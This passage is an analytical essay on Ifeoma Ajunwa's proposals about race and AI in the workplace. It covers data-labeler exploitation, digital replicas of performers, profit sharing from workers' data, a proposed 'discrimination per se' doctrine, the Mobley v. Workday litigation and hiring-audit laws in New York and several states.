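Sama is winding down and selling its assets, and it blames the lawsuits, as Perrigo reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). Former workers who win in court may therefore collect little from Sama, so the liability of clients such as Meta matters more.

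The Kenyan case is strong evidence of exploitation but less clear evidence about race. Companies also buy this labor in Colombia, India and the Philippines, where wages are low and workers have little bargaining power. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers and found studies in which algorithms gave workers fewer tasks because of their region or profile. Region often overlaps with race, and colonial history helps explain why some regions are poor, but few of these studies separate race from nationality or local wages.

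### Lambs and canaries

In the Georgetown essay, Ajunwa uses science fiction to ask why societies accept this kind of suffering. She begins with Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), about a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy closet. Everyone knows about the child, and most people accept the arrangement. A few leave, but nobody rescues the child. Ajunwa objects that Le Guin never mentions the child's race, so readers can't see why the city finds this victim acceptable.

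In "The Space Traders," a story by the legal scholar Derrick Bell, aliens offer the United States gold, safe nuclear energy and chemicals that clean up pollution in exchange for all its Black citizens. A majority accepts, and the aliens take about twenty million people away on Martin Luther King Jr. Day. The legal scholars Richard Delgado and Jean Stefancic wrote a hopeful ending in which 93% of voters refuse the trade. Ajunwa finds that ending too optimistic and writes her own.

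In her version, the aliens let the country choose which group to give up. The president's nine advisers first vote eight to one to hand over Black Americans. They then consider proposals to give up women and people with genetic defects and begin thinking about their own wives and disabled children. When they vote again on Black Americans, six of the nine refuse. The president decides to overrule them, but the aliens reveal that they are taking the chosen group to safety and that the country left behind will destroy itself within fifteen years.

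Ajunwa contrasts a sacrificial lamb with a miner's canary, an image she takes from the legal scholars Lani Guinier and Gerald Torres. People expect the lamb to die and believe that its death will benefit them. Miners hope the canary will live, and if it collapses, they know that the air is poisonous and they must get out. Treating Black workers as canaries rather than lambs means looking for what is harming them, because it may soon harm everyone else, instead of accepting their losses as necessary for progress in AI. She identifies three such dangers: exploitation at work, the erosion of personhood, and hidden discrimination.

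This leads Ajunwa to linked fate, the belief that what happens to one's group affects one's own life. The political scientist Michael Dawson used the idea in 1994 to explain Black political behavior, and Ajunwa wants people to extend it to everyone affected by AI. A 2019 Pew survey that she cites shows how hard this would be. Black adults were the most likely to say that events affecting their racial group affected them, while only about a quarter of white adults felt strongly linked to other white people. More encouragingly for her, white adults with more education were more likely to feel linked to other racial groups.

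The canary argument depends on the danger spreading, which it sometimes does. The pymetrics models, for example, disadvantaged Asian applicants as well as Black ones. But a chatbot user in Ohio benefits from cheap labeling in Nairobi and may never face similar harm. The labeler is then less like a canary in a mine than like the child in Omelas, whose suffering benefits everyone else, and an appeal to the user's own safety won't help. The user has to care because the labeler's suffering matters in itself, which Ajunwa also believes but the canary image obscures. Her story shows another weakness in the argument, since the advisers do come to see that their fates are linked, yet the president can still ignore them because their vote isn't binding.

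### A virtual model and scanned actors

Ajunwa extends her argument to creative work with two terms of her own. One, "AI Blackface," describes cases such as Shudu, a dark-skinned virtual model who appeared on Instagram in 2017 and later modeled for Fenty Beauty and Balmain. Cameron-James Wilson, a 28-year-old white man, created her. Ajunwa compares him with Thomas D. Rice, a white performer who made his career in the 1830s playing a character called Jim Crow. She argues that in both cases a white man profits from an invented Black person while real Black performers lose opportunities.

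The comparison is stronger on money than on ridicule, since Rice invited audiences to laugh at Black people, whereas Wilson presented Shudu as glamorous. Shudu is also a poor example of AI, because Wilson built her with 3D modeling software. Image generators have since made such figures much cheaper to produce, which strengthens the economic worry, but Ajunwa does not count the jobs that Black models have lost to them.

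Ajunwa makes a much larger claim with her other term, "virtual slavery." The scanned film extra in her main example never learned how the production would use her image. In her 2025 essay, Ajunwa adds that five extras told the American broadcaster NPR that they hadn't felt free to refuse because they feared retaliation.

The standard international definition of forced labor, from a 1930 treaty, is work that someone has not offered voluntarily and does under threat of a penalty. The fear of losing future work might bring the scanning session closer to that definition, although the extras had chosen the job and could leave. The later use of the scan doesn't fit, because the actor does no work when a studio animates her image. Ajunwa's other examples are holograms of dead musicians, including Tupac Shakur, Whitney Houston and Frank Zappa. The dead cannot perform forced labor, and the inclusion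 of Zappa, who was white, suggests the practice isn't specifically racial.

Ajunwa says that the legal issues are "both about consent and compensation," and her later proposals support that reading. In 2025 she praised union contracts that let performers license digital copies of their voices for a fee. A better contract cannot make slavery lawful, but if consent and fair pay would make the scans acceptable, the problem with the scans was the terms of the deal.

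### Who should profit from workers' data?

The scanned extras and the Kenyan labelers both produced data that companies could profit from long after the work ended. Ajunwa calls such data "captured capital" in her 2025 essay. It is "captured" because workers often have to give it up to get or keep a job, and "capital" because an employer can sell it or use it to automate work. She suspects, for example, that companies develop tracking wristbands partly to teach robots how people handle stock. Her evidence, Amazon's 2018 wristband patent and its later use of humanoid robots, makes the connection plausible but doesn't show that wristband data trained the robots.

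Ajunwa considers John Locke's theory that people own what they create through labor, but finds it inadequate because data usually comes from many people together. She puts more weight on California's privacy law, which lets workers see their data, ask for its deletion and opt out of its sale. Those rights give workers some control but don't entitle them to a share of the profits. Profit sharing would need new law, and she proposes three ways to provide it.

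One proposal is to treat workers' data as a stake in the company. Workers at each firm would elect a data council to negotiate over what the firm collects and how it uses it, and they would receive part of the gains from automation. Suppose a company with 1,000 workers gains $10 million by automating with their data. A 10% stake would be worth $1 million, or $1,000 per worker. Ajunwa leaves the percentage open, and the payment also depends on who is eligible. If 4,000 former workers had also contributed data and shared the money, each person would get $200, and neither amount would replace a lost salary.

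Ajunwa admits that data may be worth most in aggregate, which makes it hard to say what any one person is owed. If deleting any one worker's records would reduce the company's gain by only $10, paying each of the 1,000 workers that amount would distribute just $10,000. Yet the company would gain nothing without their combined records. A council would have to bargain over the total and then choose a rule for dividing it. Ajunwa also worries that councils would lack technical expertise and accept quick payments without seeing the long-term consequences.

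Licensing avoids some of this by setting a price in advance. Ajunwa's model is a January 2024 agreement between the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Replica Studios, an AI voice company. It sets minimum pay, adds fees based on how many lines a project uses, and lets performers keep their voices out of new works. But actors have distinctive voices and a union that had just held a 118-day strike. A warehouse worker's arm movements are much easier to replace with someone else's, and Ajunwa concedes that no existing union represents everyone whose data firms capture.

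Ajunwa's most ambitious proposal is a guaranteed income for workers displaced by AI. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, would ask its member states to tax companies that plan to automate, and the money would go into a worldwide fund. This avoids having to put a price on anyone's data, but governments would have to agree on the tax and decide which companies were planning to automate, and companies would try to avoid being classified that way. Ajunwa accepts that an international scheme might seem far-fetched before any country has run a national one.

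The stake model is particularly hard to apply to the Kenyan labelers who open Ajunwa's essay. They worked for Sama, so a council of OpenAI's own employees wouldn't represent them. Gig drivers could be excluded in the same way. To help the people she is most concerned about, Ajunwa would have to base council membership on who produced the data, regardless of who employed them.

A review in Jotwell compares Ajunwa's essay with Dubal's *Data Laws at Work*, which argues that even Europe's privacy rights fail at work because individuals lack the independence to use them. Dubal would limit what employers can do with data by requiring disclosure, regular impact assessments and outside audits, and by banning them from letting algorithms decide pay, discipline or dismissal. Ajunwa replied to the review that her central argument was about workers sharing in the profits when their data is used to automate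 the workplace.

The reviewer thinks the law should make more use of both sharing data profits with workers and Dubal's bans, but the two can conflict. Workers who receive a share of the profits have a reason to accept more surveillance, including surveillance that burdens their Black colleagues most. Dubal's bans would do more for a driver who loses work because of prejudiced ratings, since he needs protection from the algorithm long before his employer automates his job. The bans would help the Kenyan labelers much less, because producing data was their job. A share of the profits would suit them better, provided they kept their claim to it after their data passed from Sama to OpenAI.

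## What civil-rights rules does Ajunwa want for AI at work, and would they work?

Ajunwa relies mainly on civil-rights law to protect job applicants, who would gain nothing from a share of data profits if hiring software rejected them. In February 2020 she asked a U.S. House subcommittee for three changes: mandatory audits and certification of automated hiring systems, a requirement that the systems keep records, and a new claim under Title VII called discrimination per se. She also proposed two privacy laws, drafted with co-authors, that would stop employers from monitoring off-duty workers and protect the health data that wellness programs collect.

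Esther Lander, a lawyer who advises employers, told the same hearing that existing law was enough. Employers must already justify any selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group, and federal guidelines from 1978 explain how. Lander thought a tool that favored one zip code because the company's best workers lived there would fail under those guidelines, however strong the correlation. Vendors also could not defend a tool by calling it a "black box," because a proper study has to explain what the tool measures.

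Lander was describing what an employer must prove once an applicant has built a case, but Ajunwa is worried about applicants who never build one. Jenny Yang, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told the hearing that people typically don't know why an employer turned them down.

### From a missing audit to evidence of intent

Ajunwa wants employers to audit their own hiring systems and to bring in outside auditors too. She compares this duty to workplace safety audits and the audits that securities law requires. Employers that submitted to an outside audit could display a "Fair Automated Hiring Mark." She would also require every criterion in the software to help predict whether a person can do the job, which would rule out many measures of cultural fit.

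Discrimination per se would give the auditing duty some force. Ajunwa models it on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law can itself establish negligence. In an 1889 Minnesota case, a drugstore clerk sold poison without the label that state law required, and the customer died. Because the statute had already set the duty, the clerk's violation established negligence. Ajunwa also cites a tenant who slipped on ice near a leaking faucet she had reported. The landlord argued that she knew about the leak too, but the court expected him to have "superior knowledge" of his own building. An employer with its own hiring algorithm has a similar advantage over applicants, because only the employer can see its results.

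Suppose Denise, the rejected sales applicant, sues. The employer's tool advanced 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 300 of 1,000 Black applicants, and the employer never checked. To win a disparate impact claim today, Denise has to obtain those figures, identify the practice that caused the gap, and overcome the employer's defense that the job requires that practice. Under Ajunwa's doctrine, the court would treat the employer's willful failure to audit and correct the tool as initial evidence that it intended to discriminate. Denise would then get a hearing, where the employer could still win but would have to prove that its practice was not discriminatory.

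Denise might also recover more money. A plaintiff who proves disparate impact under Title VII can get back pay and a court order to change the practice. Congress reserved compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination, and capped them at $300,000 per person for the largest employers. Intentional race discrimination also violates the 1866 contracts statute, which has no cap. Denise's eligibility for these damages would depend on how Congress wrote the new law, because Ajunwa describes discrimination per se both as a way to infer intent and as a third kind of claim.

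Ajunwa reassures employers that they can still establish business necessity fairly easily, but Title VII does not allow that defense against a claim of intentional discrimination. The new law would have to say which defenses apply.

The comparison with negligence has a more basic weakness, because the missing label proved that the clerk was careless, not that he meant to kill anyone. An employer that never audits may also be careless, or may not understand the software it bought. Ajunwa's word "willfully" helps by limiting the doctrine to employers that knew they had a duty and ignored it, but that is still closer to recklessness than to intent. It would be simpler to make failing to audit a violation in itself, with its own damages.

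No court or legislature appears to have adopted Ajunwa's discrimination per se rule. A California regulation in force since October 2025 comes closest, by making evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. A California court can therefore count the lack of an audit against an employer, but it does not have to presume that the employer intended to discriminate.

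Ajunwa expects employers to complain that the standard is vague and the burden too heavy. She replies that courts always need time to work out a new doctrine, and that companies already have to supervise human recruiters. She also argues that employers can pay for audits with some of the money that hiring software saves them. This is convincing for a large corporation, but a small firm that rents its software may have too few applicants for useful statistics and no access to the model. The vendor could test the tool more cheaply for all its clients at once, although the pymetrics records show that pooled results can hide gaps in particular jobs.

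Vendors also object that audits would expose trade secrets. Ajunwa sees this use of intellectual property law as one of the obstacles that make mandatory audits necessary. An auditor doesn't have to publish the code to compare how many people of each race advanced, so a confidentiality agreement would solve most of the problem.

### Can an employer correct the gap?

Suppose instead that Denise's employer does audit the tool and finds the gap. It can't add points to Black applicants' scores, because in 1991 Congress banned adjusting employment test scores by race. Throwing out the results is risky. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did much better than Black candidates, and the firefighters who lost their chance at promotion sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had committed disparate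 treatment. An employer can discard results because of race only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

The legal scholar Jason Bent proposed a way around this in 2020. According to Jotwell's review, Bent would treat race-conscious changes made while designing an algorithm, before any applicant has a score, as part of an affirmative action plan rather than an attempt to undo results that people had already earned.

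Three years later the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard. The decision rested on the Constitution's equal protection guarantee and a part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money, so it did not overrule the older cases that allow some affirmative action by employers. But a company using Bent's argument now would risk the Court extending its reasoning to jobs.

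Employers have a safer option that doesn't depend on affirmative action. If the gap comes from a question about commuting time that has nothing to do with selling, they can drop the question for everyone. *Ricci* itself allows employers to consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of all races. This is easier with hiring software than with a one-time exam, because the employer can leave last year's decisions alone and change the model for next year's applicants. Ajunwa's proposed duty to "correct" a tool would be easier to defend in court if it meant removing unjustified criteria, such as the commuting question, rather than equalizing selection rates, which would expose employers to lawsuits whether or not they complied.

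### What vendors would owe applicants

Ajunwa argues that hiring platforms are brokers and should owe applicants a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in their interest like that of a doctor or trustee. She builds on Jack Balkin's idea of "information fiduciaries," companies that must not use people's data against them. But she doubts his comparison with doctors, because applicants must accept whatever terms a platform sets. She calls the platform a *tertius bifrons*, or two-faced third party, which appears to serve both sides while working for itself and the employer.

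That description is also the best argument against a full fiduciary duty. The employer pays the vendor to reject most applicants, and a vendor cannot be loyal to a hundred people competing for one job. It could owe them narrower duties, such as testing its software and not selling their data. An abstract of Ajunwa's article refers to "a fiduciary duty of care," which is more workable than a duty of loyalty.

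Ajunwa would also let applicants see the file that the software used to judge them. She relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which gives people access to reports that companies compile about them for lenders or employers. She argues that Monster and Paycor, which organize applicants' information for employers, fit the law's definition of a reporting agency. Job seekers made a similar argument when they sued the hiring-software company Eightfold in January 2026.

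Access would help someone whose file contained another person's criminal record. It would help Denise less, because her file might be accurate. She needs to know how the tool treated everyone else, which isn't in her own file, though several applicants could compare their files and look for a pattern.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best test of vendor liability so far is a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and employers rejected him every time. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing as a contractor for the same company.

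Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Title VII defines "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand over the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She gave the example of a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would lack intent because they would not know, so if the vendor were not liable, nobody would be. She rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

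Under Lin's reasoning, Workday may be liable because it acts for employers, whereas the fiduciary duty Ajunwa proposed would require vendors to be loyal to applicants. Lin's order also shows that existing law is less limited than Ajunwa feared, though it decided only that Mobley's allegations were plausible.

The 2024 order narrowed his race claim by dismissing his claims of intentional discrimination and keeping those for disparate impact, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). In June 2026 Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She did not rule on whether the software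 had harmed Asian Americans. The same order let claims under California law go ahead, even for applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly runs its screening from California.

The group action, which has drawn most of the attention, concerns age. In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that the standard at this stage is low and that employers typically ask the court to break up the group after both sides exchange evidence. The deadline to join was March 7, 2026, according to Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb (2026), one of the firms representing the plaintiffs. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal early against her ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley's race claim rests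 on a different statute, so a later win for Workday on that question would not necessarily end it.

None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, saying in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its technology considers only qualifications and does not make hiring decisions.

A May 2026 ruling on evidence may matter more to Ajunwa's program than any of the others. A magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs' requests for Workday's bias tests and its customers' applicant data, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). Under Workday's contracts, the customers own the applicant data, so the plaintiffs may have to subpoena employers for it. Attorney-client privilege protects the tests because Workday's lawyers selected the data for them and used the results to give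 legal advice. This is very close to the problem Ajunwa described in 2020. It also shows that a duty to audit is not enough, because a company could audit every year and keep the results with its lawyers. To prevent this, courts would have to refuse to give a company credit for any audit it won't disclose.

### A regulator can stop looking

In *Automated Governance*, Ajunwa (2023) also proposes that the EEOC and the Federal Trade Commission use AI, with guardrails, to prevent racial and other discrimination by businesses. An agency could, for instance, scan hiring records from thousands of employers for gaps that no single applicant could see. Ajunwa cites a report which found that 45% of the federal agencies it studied had already tried AI tools.

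The EEOC was poorly equipped to do this even when it wanted to. Yang told the 2020 hearing that the agency lacked computer scientists who could evaluate hiring systems. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had never brought a suit of its own over an employer's use of AI. It did sue a tutoring company in 2022 over software that rejected older applicants, but that software simply applied age limits someone had programmed. In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley.

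A year later the president reversed the policy with an executive order. The order, dated April 23, 2025, told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Even excellent software for detecting racial gaps is little use to an agency under that order. The order could not repeal Title VII, so private suits like Mobley's continue, but they are expensive, and few rejected applicants know that they have a claim.

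The Justice Department has since concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines violate the Constitution, which also weakens Lander's assurance that existing rules were enough. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, disputes the department's claim that the law forces employers to favor some groups. She points out that the law protects workers of every race and forbids only disparities that the job does not justify. The department also relied on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a Supreme Court case about drawing an election district by race. Burrows replies that the case concerned intentional use of race, while the employment rule is neutral.

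Burrows is right about what the statute requires, but her answer doesn't fully account for how employers behave. A company worried about lawsuits may aim for equal numbers just to avoid one. That risk is a reason to make the job-relatedness defense clear and usable, but it hardly justifies letting employers keep tests that measure nothing relevant to the job.

### Audits in New York, rules in the states

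New York City has enforced a bias-audit law since July 2023. An employer that uses software to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants, but the law does not require the software to pass the audit.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 reports and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may not have used such software, and others could decide for themselves that theirs fell outside the definition, so a missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. This is a serious flaw, because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law. The state comptroller reported in December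 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Discrimination per se could help here by giving applicants a reason to check whether audits are missing and employers a reason to publish them. For that to work, the law would need to define more clearly which tools it covers, or employers would keep exempting themselves.

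Several states have put more weight on results. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait. California's regulation also requires employers to keep data from automated systems for four years, in line with Ajunwa's call for records. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that came close to the duty of care she proposes, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. As passed, the law presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it had followed the law's requirements, including impact assessments. Ajunwa would instead presume against a company that had not audited its systems.

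### Workers whom Title VII barely reaches

In her handbook chapter, Ajunwa asks legislatures to study a bill's racial effects before passing it, according to Jotwell's review. Iowa has done this for some criminal-justice bills since 2008. A study of a bill that let employers screen automatically for old convictions, for example, could estimate how many Black applicants would lose access to jobs. But legislators would have no duty to act on the estimate and could pass the bill anyway.

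Better auditing would not solve the main problem for the prisoners, undocumented immigrants and guest workers whom Ajunwa also wants to protect. Courts often hold that prisoners who work are not employees. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that an undocumented worker whose employer had illegally fired him for supporting a union could not collect back pay. Letting guest workers change employers without losing their visas would probably help them more than any rule about algorithms.

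Ajunwa also wants labor protections that cross borders, which the Kenyan data labelers need. International Labour Organization conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, and the United States has ratified 14. A national law on supply chains is more promising. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to identify and prevent serious abuses by their subsidiaries and suppliers.

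In the Georgetown essay, Ajunwa finds a moral basis for these duties in Ubuntu, an African philosophy she explains with a Zulu saying, "a person is a person through other people." The AI ethicist Sabelo Mhlambi argues that Western thought has made it easier to exclude people by tying personhood to rationality. Under Ubuntu, a company in San Francisco could not treat the labeler in Nairobi as somebody else's concern. The philosophy explains why the company should care, but not what a court could order it to do. A law like France's would turn that moral obligation into a duty workers could enforce.

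Ajunwa's practical counterpart to Ubuntu is equity by design, which means including vulnerable people as "full participants and architects" when companies build AI. She adopts ten principles from the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock. One of them, judging a design by its effect on a community rather than the designer's intentions, is close to disparate impact. Others, such as treating the designer as a facilitator, would be almost impossible to enforce. A legislature could require a vendor to test a hiring tool with disabled applicants and former prisoners before selling it, record the problems they found, and explain in writing why it left any unfixed. A former prisoner in such a test could have warned the vendor about filters for employment gaps.
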